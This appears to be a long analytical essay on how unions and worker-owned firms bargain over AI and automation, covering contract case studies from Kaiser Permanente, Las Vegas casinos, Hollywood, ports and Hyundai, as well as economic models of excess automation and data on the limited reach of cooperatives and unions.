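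Some unions fought hard and got nothing. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company decided to move its Brooklyn factory to Virginia, and the union provisionally accepted severance and early retirement terms. The deal collapsed when the union kept campaigning against the move. Six hundred workers then occupied the plant, and the company withdrew its offer. Six months after the plant closed, 74 percent of the former workers surveyed by the union had no job. The company was relocating rather than automating, but the case shows how little a strike can achieve when the employer no longer needs the workplace.

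Another kind of bargain spread the work instead of paying people to give it up. In January 1962, nine thousand New York construction electricians struck for eight days and won a 25-hour week. They still worked at least 30 hours, with the hours beyond 25 paid as overtime, and the mediator who monitored the deal found that it created fewer jobs than expected. But to help cover the cost, the union took on about a thousand new apprentices. More than 200 were Black or Puerto Rican, in a trade that had mostly admitted the sons of its own members. The electricians had plenty of work at the time, which made it easier to let others in.

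Case histories also can't show what would have happened without the bargain. The West Coast dockworkers had a wartime boom in the 1960s and federal wage controls in the 1970s, and either could have affected their jobs and pay as much as the agreements did. New York's docks are a rough comparison, but they differed from the West Coast's in too many other ways to show the effect of the union's strategy alone. Neither the West Coast ports nor New York kept a record of the people who would have become longshoremen if the work had still needed 35,000 of them.

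## What unions have negotiated over AI, and what it has changed

Few unions today could win lifetime jobs, as New York's newspaper printers did in 1974, but many have put rules about AI into their contracts. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 US union contracts and collected clauses about technology from over 175 of them. The inventory shows the range of terms unions have won, but it doesn't measure how common each one is.

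Many clauses still refer to "technology" in general, but newer ones increasingly name generative AI or software that makes decisions about workers. In *Automation meets arbitration*, Malone reports Kresge's observation that the clauses often focus on process, such as when managers must tell workers about a new system. Some protect workers from blame when an automated system makes a mistake. Others stop employers from using productivity gains to justify heavier workloads.

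The examples below come from Kresge's earlier review of contracts.

| What the clause does | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice and information | The employer must estimate how many people the new work will need |
| Joint committee | Union and management review a plan before it takes effect |
| Ban on replacement | The employer can't lay off or demote anyone because of new technology |
| Retraining | UPS must give new tasks created by technology to union members and train them |
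| Severance or early retirement | Workers aged 53 or over can leave on 80 to 85 percent of their pay until 65 |
| Share of savings | Wages rise when an innovation lets fewer people do the work |

Under the last kind of clause, some unions have won shorter hours at full pay, and one won bonuses and extra time off for people in facilities that automation keeps running around the clock. Kresge doesn't count these clauses, but they are probably rare. None of the recent agreements described below gives workers a fixed percentage of the savings from an AI system.

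### Kaiser Permanente gives workers a say but keeps the decision

The fullest account of a negotiation over AI is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). The researchers observed the 2025 talks between Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit US health insurer and hospital group with more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of them. The unions expected AI to change their members' work and wanted a say before it did; they were not responding to a dispute over a particular system.

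Seventeen representatives from each side deliberated for more than 150 hours. They disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted workers to help define the problem an AI system was meant to solve, before anyone chose the system. Some managers thought workers could not realistically be involved until Kaiser began planning how to introduce it. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, probably in part because Kaiser's regions and departments buy so much technology separately.

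*AI and Technology* (2025), negotiated by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, creates a national task force of five union and five management representatives. The task force discusses and can make recommendations about technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regions, but Kaiser still decides what to buy. More than 3,500 small teams of Kaiser workers and managers can also now suggest uses for AI in their own departments.

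Kaiser must tell the unions about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance. If it doesn't, a union has to complain under its local contract, because the agreement rules out using the national dispute procedure. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but acknowledge that its opening statement of values sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails."

The negotiators barely discussed layoffs, because an older agreement already protects these workers when Kaiser restructures or introduces technology. That protection dates from the early years of Kaiser's partnership with its unions, which began in 1997, and it proved useful when the company moved to electronic medical records. A union without such a guarantee would gain much less by copying only the AI agreement.

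Kaiser's workers can also receive a share of some savings. A joint task force set up earlier looks for ways to cut costs, which helps meet targets that trigger bonuses across the workforce. The negotiators considered making this group responsible for AI but decided it already had too much to do. Kochan and colleagues were also concerned that treating AI as a way to cut costs might favor systems that replace people. Like shares in an ESOP, these bonuses give workers who are confident of keeping their own jobs a reason to welcome automation that eliminates other people's jobs.

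Kaiser and the unions settled the AI terms in August 2025, but their wage talks broke down. The unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck for four weeks early in 2026. They eventually accepted Kaiser's October offer of a 21.5 percent raise over four years. The AI terms remained as an addendum to the local contracts. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), the 52 local contracts cover more than 61,000 employees.

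Kochan presented ideas about worker involvement in AI to both sides before and during the talks, so he was not a complete outsider. Kaiser and the unions could also comment on a draft of the study. The study describes how they reached an agreement, but it can't yet show whether the task force has changed any AI system.

MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, a summary of the study, states that the researchers found workers more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them. In the study, this is an argument that the union representatives made during the negotiations and that managers seemed to accept, not a result the researchers measured.

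In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026), Kaiser call-center nurses complain that AI and monitoring software already in use put speed and savings ahead of good care. These nurses were preparing for their own contract talks, so the Alliance's agreement probably doesn't cover them.

### Las Vegas casinos pay workers whom technology replaces

Hotel workers began bargaining over software both because it made their work worse and because it might replace them. Fortune describes an app that set the order in which Marriott's housekeepers cleaned rooms. It sent them back and forth between floors and past nearby rooms that needed cleaning, and they worried that managers would discipline them for falling behind. They went on strike in 2018, partly over such technology, and won 165 days' notice of new systems.

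The union UNITE HERE has nearly 300,000 members. Schwalb (2023), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told US senators that robots, surveillance and software that directs people's work increasingly affect the union's members.

The Culinary Union, UNITE HERE's Nevada affiliate, represents about 60,000 hospitality workers. In 2018 it won six months' notice of technology that would affect jobs, and the right to negotiate over how employers introduced it, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AI is already shaping the future of Las Vegas’ hospitality industry*.

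In 2023 the union nearly went on strike before the largest casino companies agreed to new five-year contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports that Caesars would have to offer retraining, severance and continued benefits to workers affected by new technology. In *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, put the severance at $2,000 for every year worked.

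For someone earning $50,000 a year, this is about two weeks' pay per year of service. That would help with a few months of job hunting but wouldn't make up for losing a career.

The payment may still affect which machines are worth buying. In the earlier example, a conventional firm replaces 40 workers with a system that costs $1 million a year and saves $2 million in wages. If the 40 have worked there for ten years on average, the firm owes them $800,000 and recovers it in less than ten months. If the system cost $1.9 million a year, the firm would need eight years to recover the $800,000 and probably wouldn't buy it. Severance therefore discourages so-so automation more than it discourages productive machines. But workers get the same amount however much the machine saves, so severance doesn't give them a share of the savings.

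It can be hard to show that AI caused a job loss. A hotel might introduce a chatbot that changes nothing at first, then cut its reception staff two years later when the chatbot has improved. Pappageorge says the contract covers such delayed effects. But a hotel could blame the cuts on poor business, or not replace people who leave, and the union might then struggle to claim anything.

Pappageorge also says that the union has invoked its technology protections "multiple times every month" since 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. The union could be invoking them to ask for information or object to late notice, so we can't tell from this how many people kept a job or received severance.

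The Culinary Union has since extended its demands to data. It says its contract with Resorts World, another Las Vegas casino, includes a right to privacy from tracking technology and a right to bargain over systems that track employees' location or messages.

New York's hotel union has gone further on new technology, by its own account. The Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security* says employers could previously introduce technology on their own authority. Under a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2034, they must give 120 days' notice and bargain with the union before making any change. Unlike the printers after 1974, the hotel workers can negotiate over each new system. They may not have a veto, because US law often lets an employer go ahead once talks reach a genuine deadlock, unless the contract prevents it.

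UNITE HERE doesn't think contracts are enough. Aramayo, testifying for the union before a Senate committee, asked Congress for rules on bias and transparency and for money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

### Hollywood and the East Coast ports limit replacement directly

Hollywood's writers and actors won contract terms on AI in 2023, after two long strikes. The writers feared that studios would generate a script with AI and pay a person a lower fee to fix it. Under their contract, a studio can't treat an AI-generated draft as another writer's work, so it can't use the draft to reduce the pay or credit of the writer who rewrites it. A studio also can't require a writer to use AI.

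The actors' contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the actor's consent to create one. If it makes a replica during a production and uses it for scenes the actor didn't film, it must pay the actor for the days it estimates they would have worked. The actor therefore keeps the wages that the replica would otherwise have saved the studio. Makeup artists and drivers who would have worked on those days receive nothing under this clause.

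Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have some of the strictest limits on automation in any US contract. Employers can't use equipment that runs without human involvement, and they need the union's agreement on staffing before they introduce partly automated equipment.

In June 2024 the dockworkers' union broke off contract talks after learning that an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without its members. It struck for three days that October over pay and automation. The contract that followed raised wages by 62 percent over six years and kept the ban on full automation. Dockworkers can defend such a ban because they can still shut down ports by striking, as they could in the 1960s. The ban protects existing jobs, but it applies to machines that would greatly raise productivity as well as those that would raise it only a little.

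Workers in some occupations don't want that kind of protection. The economist Jeremy Schwartz told Malone that teachers may see AI as a tool that makes lesson planning easier, while dockworkers tend to see new systems as a direct threat to their jobs.

Journalists have tested whether a union can enforce AI terms without a strike. The NewsGuild, their main US union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Reporters at Politico took management to arbitration over AI tools that had produced inaccurate material. In late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its promises of notice and human oversight. Those promises were specific enough for an outsider to judge whether Politico had kept them. Kaiser's commitment to include employees' views would be much harder to judge.

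### Hyundai's workers bargained before the robots arrived

Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, controls Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In June 2026, Hyundai's workers voted by 92 percent to authorize a strike and demanded a veto over robots in the company's factories (Stan 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The union planned to use the threat of a strike to win job protections before Atlas arrived (Lee 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

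Hyundai disputed this account, replying that the first Atlas robots would work only at a US plant, starting in 2028, and that the union's current demands were about pay and working conditions, according to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Both sides could be partly right, since a union can use one strike to press several demands. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, thought the union had already accepted that robots would take jobs and wanted a deal to limit the harm.

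Hyundai and its workers settled in August, after the workers went on strike (Carscoops, *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs*, 2026). Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers over two years and to work with the union when it introduces new technology, according to *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026), in the Korean outlet Newsway.

Unlike most technology agreements, the hiring promise benefits people who don't yet work there. But it doesn't set a minimum size for the workforce, which will still shrink if more than 500 production workers retire or leave in those two years. The promise to work together also gives the union less power than a veto would.

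The union's contract doesn't apply in the United States. If Hyundai uses the robots there first, it could expand production there instead of automating its Korean plants, much as shipping companies moved container packing to inland warehouses that the dockworkers' union didn't control.

| Agreement | What prompted it | Who decides on the technology | Who gets paid | How workers can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
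| Kaiser Permanente | The expected spread of AI | Kaiser, after joint discussion | No new payment | Local complaints about monitoring; otherwise mostly persuasion |
| Las Vegas casinos | Fear of job losses | The employer, after notice and talks | Displaced workers | Claims under the contract |
| Hollywood | Fear of AI scripts and replicas | Studios, with consent for replicas | Writers, and actors whom studios copy | Arbitration |
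| East Coast ports | Automated port equipment | Both sides, with full automation banned | Workers whose jobs the staffing rules keep | Contract disputes, or a strike when the contract ends |
| Hyundai | Plans for humanoid robots | Probably Hyundai, after joint talks | 500 new employees | Probably the next round of bargaining |

### What union members know about their contracts

A contract clause may do little if workers have never heard of it. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025 about electronic monitoring and automated tools that track workers, such as software that records keystrokes or monitors calls.

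Hertel-Fernandez asked union members whether their contract required the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collected, give workers access to their data, let them correct it, or let them dispute decisions based on it.

Thirty-eight percent reported at least one of these rights. Notice was the most common, at 23 percent, while only 12 percent reported a right to correct the data. Forty-two percent didn't know, and only about 20 percent said their contract contained none of the six rights. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that most members don't believe their contract covers these tools, but the survey is better evidence that members don't know their contracts than that unions have failed to bargain.

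Hertel-Fernandez also describes contracts with three or more of these rights as quite rare. But 18 percent of members reported at least three, nearly half of those who reported any.

The answers varied widely between unions. In AFSCME, a large union of public employees, 17 percent of members reported a right, compared with 55 percent in SEIU, which represents many health care and service workers. Members whose union had prepared to strike during its last negotiation were about 7 percentage points more likely to report one. This may be because employers grant these rights under pressure, or because unions willing to strike do more to tell their members what they have won.

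One result suggests that members' answers may be a poor guide to what their contracts contain. Among those whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported at least one right, compared with 36 percent of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025. It seems unlikely that unions lost interest in monitoring just as the software became more common. The group with older contracts contained only 158 people, so chance may explain part of the gap. Comparing members' answers with their contracts would help to settle the matter.

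Members who reported one of these rights agreed more strongly that they had "meaningful input" into how technology is used at their job. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, they scored about three quarters of a point higher on a five-point scale than other members, after adjusting for age, education, industry and union. That is a large gap, but the rights may not have caused it, and Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that they did. Someone who goes to union meetings is more likely both to know what the contract contains and to feel influential.

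How much influence members feel they have is also an imperfect measure of how well they are protected. Members who reported getting notice of data collection felt more influential, but those who reported limits on it did not. A limit could still protect people more than a notice does, because it covers even those who don't know about the limit.

Differences in how much workers know about monitoring also complicate comparisons between union and nonunion workers. In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, union members were 33 percent more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring. Their employers may monitor them more, or their contracts may make them better informed about it. A clause requiring employers to tell workers about monitoring could therefore make it look more common in the workplaces where unions have done most to control it.

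### What has happened to jobs and pay

Nobody has yet shown that workers with an AI clause keep their jobs longer, or earn more, than similar workers without one. Hertel-Fernandez's survey covered monitoring but not layoffs or wages, and the accounts of these agreements do not measure how the AI terms affected employment or pay. There is some evidence that unions use their rights, including the Politico ruling and Pappageorge's statement that the Culinary Union invokes its technology protections several times a month.

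The wage increases in these contracts don't show how much employers paid for permission to automate, or how much workers gave up to prevent it. Kaiser's workers won 21.5 percent and the dockworkers 62 percent, but both groups were also bargaining over inflation, profits and the cost of a strike.

Critics have no better evidence about costs. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that unions' efforts to limit AI will slow the growth of wages and the economy, in a statement to The Washington Post quoted by Malone. This worry is reasonable for a ban on fully automated ports, which could keep out equipment that would make shipping cheaper. It's less convincing for a notice period of four to six months, especially if workers use the time to find faults that would have been expensive to fix later. Kaiser's union negotiators argued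 for this reason that early involvement would speed up the introduction of new technology.

New York's hotels could provide a useful test, because their right to introduce technology without bargaining ended in July 2026. Researchers could compare them with similar hotels elsewhere before and after the change, and follow the people who were working in both groups at the time. They would also need to count new hires and agency staff, because a hotel could eventually have AI do most of the front-desk work without laying anyone off, by not replacing receptionists who leave.

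## What happens when every firm automates at once

A union can protect its members and a cooperative can share out its savings, but neither controls what other firms do. Other firms' layoffs can still hurt them, because workers are also customers. When a firm replaces some of its workers, they spend less, and most of the lost sales are other firms'. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, March 2026) models this effect and concludes that competing firms automate more than is good for their workers or their owners, and that paying workers a share of the profit does little to prevent it.

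### How the trap works

Falk and Tsoukalas model one sector of identical firms. The third column below gives values for one example, and the last column applies them to firms that each start with 100 jobs at $50,000 a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 | |
| *L* | Jobs at each firm before automation | | 100 jobs |
| *w* | Wage for one job | 1 | $50,000 |
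| *c* | Cost of having AI do the job | 0.3 | $15,000 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated job | 0.7 | $35,000 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent on the sector's goods | 0.5 | 50 cents of each dollar |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover | 0.3 | $15,000 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* | Sales the sector loses per automated job | 0.35 | $17,500 |
| *k* | How steeply the cost of adapting work to AI rises | 1 | $50,000 |
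| α | Share of its jobs that a firm automates | The firm's choice | |

The firms produce equal amounts, so each gets a seventh of the sector's sales. If a firm automates a share α of its jobs and the average across all the firms is ᾱ, its profit is:

Π₀ + *L*(*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2)

Here Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates. The terms in parentheses are the saving on wages, the firm's lost sales and the cost of adapting work to AI. The first few jobs cost almost nothing to adapt, but each one costs more than the last.

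A firm that automates one more job saves $35,000. The displaced worker then spends $17,500 less in the sector, but seven firms share that loss, so the firm itself loses only $2,500. It keeps automating until adapting one more job would cost $32,500, which happens at 65 percent:

(*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k* = 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $17,500 and stop at 35 percent:

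(*s* − ℓ) / *k* = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35

Compared with no automation, each firm's profit would be $306,250 higher if all seven automated to 35 percent, but only $81,250 higher if they all went to 65 percent. An agreement to stop at 35 percent would be hard to keep because a firm that broke it alone would gain $225,000. If all seven broke it, each would end up $225,000 worse off than under the agreement. Discussion wouldn't solve this, since a firm's most profitable choice is 65 percent whatever the others do.

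The problem is worse in sectors with many firms. A monopoly would stop at 35 percent, while a firm with thousands of rivals would ignore the lost sales and automate 70 percent. If three of the seven firms decided jointly, those three would automate 55 percent and the others would stay at 65 percent. A group of cooperatives acting together could therefore reduce excess automation in its own firms, but not in the rest of the sector.

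### Why sharing the profit changes so little

Suppose every firm had to pay all its profit to workers. The share of jobs automated would fall only from 65 to 61.25 percent.

It falls because workers spend half of this extra income in the sector. When sales drop, profit drops, so workers have less to spend and sales drop again. Automating one more job therefore reduces the sector's sales by more than before, and the firm's own one-seventh share of that loss rises from $2,500 to $4,375. But the firm still maximizes its own profit, and its rivals still bear the other six sevenths of the loss.

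In the formula, profit sharing replaces *N* with *N* − λε(*N* − 1), where ε is the share of profit that workers receive. If workers receive all the profit, the seven firms behave as four firms would without profit sharing. To bring automation down to 35 percent, the seven firms would have to pay workers twice their profit.

In the model, no firm would share profit voluntarily, because a firm that gives workers a dollar adds 50 cents to the sector's sales and gets back a seventh of that, or about 7 cents. The model leaves out any extra effort from workers who have a stake in the firm, so it doesn't explain why many real firms do share profit.

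Severance has a larger effect on automation than profit sharing, which mainly changes who receives the gain. By the same formulas, a payment of $5,000 per displaced worker would lower automation to 55.7 percent, because it makes each job more expensive to automate.

### When workers have control as well as income

Falk and Tsoukalas treat ESOPs, share grants and board representation alike, as ways of giving workers part of the profit. In each case the firm still maximizes profit, so it ignores the wages its displaced workers lose. Workers with enough control could make the firm take those losses into account.

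The following extension is not in Falk and Tsoukalas's paper. It assumes that each firm adds up its profit and the income of everyone who worked there before automation, including those it displaces. The firm then automates this share of its jobs:

(*s* − ℓ/*N* − (1 − η)*w*) / *k*

In the example so far, a displaced worker loses $35,000, the same amount the firm saves, so the firm would not automate. The example is more informative if displaced workers recover 80 percent of their wages. Each then loses $10,000 a year, and the sector loses $5,000 in sales.

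| Who decides, and what they count | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|
| Each firm counts only its profit | 68.6% |
| The same, with all profit paid to workers | 67.5% |
| Each firm also counts its workers' lost wages, but outside owners get the profit | 48.6% |
| A planner who weighs workers and outside owners equally | 40% |
| Each firm counts lost wages, and workers get all the profit | 50% |
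| A planner for an economy where workers get all the profit | 50% |

Profit-maximizing firms automate 28.6 points more than the first planner would. If firms counted lost wages, this excess would fall by 20 points, which is the distributional part. The other 8.6 points come from the demand spillover, because each firm would still ignore the sales its rivals lose.

In this model, a worker cooperative also removes the spillover, because its members both control the firm and receive its profit. At 50 percent automation, adapting one more job would cost $25,000, leaving $10,000 of the $35,000 saving, the same amount the displaced member would lose. The money would move from that member to others who spend it in the same way, so other firms would lose no customers.

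Falk and Tsoukalas's result about worker equity therefore applies to ownership without control, such as most ESOPs. The better result for cooperatives requires that members spend profit as readily as wages, and that the firm take into account everyone it displaces. The second condition would fail in Ward's income-maximizing firm, which would ignore the members it expelled, and could fail in a cooperative that ignored its hired workers.

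### Cheaper goods and new jobs

In the basic model, AI does exactly as much work as the people it replaces, so the sector's output never changes. When customers spend less, prices fall until the firms sell everything they make. If all seven firms go from 35 to 65 percent automation, each loses another $525,000 in sales, but its customers pay $525,000 less for the same goods. Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money, which leaves out customers' gain from lower prices.

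The extra automation is still wasteful in this example. Automating the additional 30 jobs at each firm costs $750,000 for adaptation and $450,000 a year in AI fees, while the 30 displaced workers together earn at most $450,000 a year elsewhere. The result depends heavily on those earnings. If displaced workers recovered all their wages, competing firms would automate the right amount, and if the workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are more likely to lose income, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

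The effect of automation can depend on whether displaced workers have other work to move to. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where workers catch fish and pick coconuts for a few owners. If machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts and can buy cheaper fish. If machines take over both, the workers have no income to spend and the owners already have all they want, so most of the machines stand idle. In a numerical example, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and output falls by nearly half.

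The essay concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to buy. Weak demand could still slow growth. Workers might also suffer badly even if the economy grows, since they may get none of the new income.

### Other sectors and the central bank

Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, since layoffs reduce spending everywhere. But a central bank can respond to weak spending across an economy. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how much this could matter with an example in which automation raises the economy's potential output by 10 percent and capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. Workers spend everything they earn, but capital owners save much of their income.

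If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output eventually falls by about 7 percent, even though the economy could produce more. Output rises if the bank instead keeps everyone employed. Workers consume less at first because their share of income has fallen, but later consume more than they did before automation. The bank may have to accept higher inflation early on, and it can't cut rates much below zero if demand stays weak. Fornaro and Wolf's model suggests that the demand spillover needn't cause a slump if policy responds well, though they don't predict whether one will happen.

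*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) adds saving, investment and flexible prices. Automation lowers consumption in a scenario where ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers are highly exposed and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises consumption in another scenario where ownership is broader, productivity gains are larger and the other conditions are more favorable. Because the scenarios differ in several ways, they don't isolate the effect of ownership. A rough comparison with US data puts the US economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

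Differences between firms could make the total loss larger. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers what happens if the more a firm automates, the harder it is for the workers it displaces to find new jobs. If all firms are identical, this assumption doesn't change Falk and Tsoukalas's automation rates. If firms automate at different rates, the total loss is larger because the firms that displace the most workers also leave them with the worst job prospects. Automation rates would probably differ in a sector with both cooperatives and conventional firms.

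Some replies have been less technical. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* dismisses a popular scenario in which AI causes a financial crash and 10 percent unemployment by 2028, but doesn't address Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, accepts their remedy, a tax on automation, but wants firms to be able to avoid it by sharing the gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay. That would protect workers' spending but remove most of the wage saving, so few firms would choose it without outside pressure.

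Falk and Tsoukalas say that AI has not yet displaced people on the scale their model describes. They suggest looking for sectors where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. Customer support and software are two places to start.

### When firms could settle on either outcome

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) reaches a different result for local service firms, such as law offices and design studios. A firm that keeps its specialists can charge more and spends less on AI per dollar of sales, but it must pay them even when business is slow, while an automated firm pays for AI only as orders arrive.

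Suppose a firm with a $1 million-a-year team of specialists keeps 90 cents of each sales dollar after AI fees, and a firm without a team keeps 60 cents. The team adds 30 cents per dollar, so it pays for itself if annual sales exceed about $3.3 million. Suppose also that the specialists spend 80 percent of their pay locally. If every firm keeps its team, this spending helps give each firm $3.7 million in sales, and all the teams are worth keeping. If every firm automates, sales fall to $2.9 million per firm. A team would then add only $870,000 to a firm's income before wages, so a firm that rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated would lose $130,000 a year.

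Each firm earns about $2.3 million in the first case and $1.7 million in the second, yet both outcomes are stable. Which one the firms reach can depend on their expectations. Banerjee and Wang conclude that temporary payments from automated firms to firms with teams could restore the better outcome, which would then sustain itself. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, the incentive to automate too much always persists.

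Local ownership doesn't solve the problem. Resident owners may spend the saved wages nearby, but automated firms still send more of each sales dollar to an AI supplier elsewhere. Banerjee and Wang find that, for a given ratio of sales to payroll, local ownership lets a wider range of technologies produce the trap. Under other conditions, it can make keeping the team the only stable outcome. This model assumes residents own shares in profit-maximizing firms, so it doesn't show what a cooperative would do.

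### Can a restrained cooperative survive?

Declining to automate some jobs costs a cooperative little when automating them would have saved little. In the extension above, a cooperative that automates 50 percent of its jobs while its rivals automate 68.6 percent has yearly costs about $99,500 higher than theirs, a difference equal to 2 percent of the original payroll. Its members keep about $186,000 in wages they would otherwise have lost, so as a group they gain more than they lose.

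Falling prices are harder to cope with. If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their wages, as in the earlier case, and adapting work to AI costs nothing, the six rivals automate every job. Each firm originally had $5 million in sales and spent it all on wages. Once the rivals' 600 workers cut their spending, the sector's prices fall by about 32 percent, and members of a cooperative that refuses to automate earn about $33,800 each instead of $50,000. They can still buy as much of the sector's own product as before, but about a third less of everything else.

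Automating wouldn't help the cooperative's members, because the AI would save $35,000 a job and each displaced member would lose the same amount. They would probably stay, since other jobs would pay them only $15,000. A conventional firm that kept 100 workers at $50,000 would lose $1.5 million a year and eventually have to cut pay, dismiss people or close. A cooperative with flexible pay can last longer, but its survival wouldn't mean that its members were doing well.

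If AI also does more work than the people it replaces, holding out costs the cooperative much more. Suppose each automated job produces 50% more. The cooperative then loses market share to its rivals, and its share of sales falls from a seventh to a tenth. Counting both their share of the profit and what they could earn elsewhere, its members earn about $23,200 each, compared with $33,800 if they had automated too. Falk and Tsoukalas find that this competition for market share worsens excess automation.

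Customers' willingness to pay for human work could offset some of that disadvantage. In the example based on Banerjee and Wang, the specialists' team adds $870,000 to the firm's income in an automated market, so a cooperative could keep the team if the specialists accepted 13 percent less than their usual combined pay of $1 million. They might accept this for a few years if they expected other firms to rebuild their teams. If no other firms did, the best-paid specialists would have good reason to leave for another region.

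## How far worker ownership and union agreements could spread

A cooperative or a union has more power over automation when rival firms are under similar control, but few US firms are worker-owned. *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces 2025* (Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives, 2026) identified 820 cooperatives and similarly run firms, with about 13,500 workers. It estimates the true totals at 1,300 firms and 16,000 workers, or about one private-sector worker in 8,500. Half of the firms have eight workers or fewer.

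The number of firms is growing. PLANSPONSOR's *ESOPs Gained More than 1M Participants in a Decade, per DOL* puts it at 323 in 2014. But much of the recent growth in workers comes from a few large cooperatives, especially of drivers, and self-driving cars could take over the drivers' work.

ESOPs cover about 10.9 million employees, or 8 percent of the private-sector workforce, according to NCEO's *A Statistical Snapshot of ESOPs* (2026). Most of them work for publicly traded companies, where the plans own little of the firm. Only about 1 million people work for companies owned mostly by their employees, according to Levine's *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2024), a study for the state of California. ESOPs held more than $2 trillion in assets in 2023, but less than a fifth of that was the employers' own stock.

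Unions represented 11.2 percent of US employees in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Today's AI works mainly with text, numbers and code, and unions are weakest in the industries that do most of this work. Union members make up 0.8 percent of employees in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. Teachers are an exception, since about a third of workers in education, training and library jobs belong to a union.

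Coverage is much higher in parts of Europe. Collective agreements cover 98 percent of employees in France, 92 percent in Spain and 49 percent in Germany, but only 12 percent in Poland, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*. Even where national coverage is high, office work can have the same gap. Dutch coverage is 72.5 percent overall but 17.4 percent in specialist business services, according to WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025). These figures also include agreements that have no terms about technology.

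### Why so few firms belong to their workers

California's POWER Act of 2022 required a study of whether a federation of worker-owned staffing agencies could create better jobs. Levine's team, which carried out the study, widened the question to worker ownership in general. The study relied mainly on case studies, interviews and earlier research, which can show that an obstacle to worker ownership exists but not how many more worker-owned firms would form without it.

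Most workers have little money to invest. Only a third of families in the bottom half of the income distribution own any stocks, and half of those own less than about $12,600 worth, according to NCEO. Half of US cooperatives charge $875 or less for a member's share, but the company stock in private firms' ESOPs is worth about $83,000 per participant, which is more than most people could save.

California law makes it harder for cooperatives to raise money from their members. A member who pays more than $1,000 for a share must register the investment with the state, which Levine describes as complex and costly. If each member of the 100-member cooperative in the earlier examples bought a $1,000 share, the cooperative would raise $100,000, a tenth of what the AI system costs per year.

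A cooperative that can't raise enough from its members has to borrow. Loans backed by the federal Small Business Administration require an owner's personal guarantee, but no single member can reasonably guarantee a debt that everyone shares. Other lenders often don't understand how cooperatives work. Levine notes that several specialist funds report repayment rates above 98 percent, which suggests ordinary banks are too cautious. But these funds choose their borrowers carefully, and some adjust repayments to what the cooperative can afford, so a bank with standard terms might lose more.

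Founders and retiring owners also have reasons to prefer investors. A cooperative's shares usually don't rise in value, so a founder who expects fast growth would give up most of the gain. A retiring owner who sells to an investor can often collect the full price at once, while one who sells to employees may have to lend them part of it. Levine estimates that turning a business into a cooperative takes 12 to 18 months and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An ESOP often costs hundreds of thousands. Tax law partly makes up for these drawbacks by letting an owner who sells at least 30 percent of a company to an ESOP postpone the tax on the gain. Sales to certain cooperatives also qualify, but Levine knows of none that has used the tax break.

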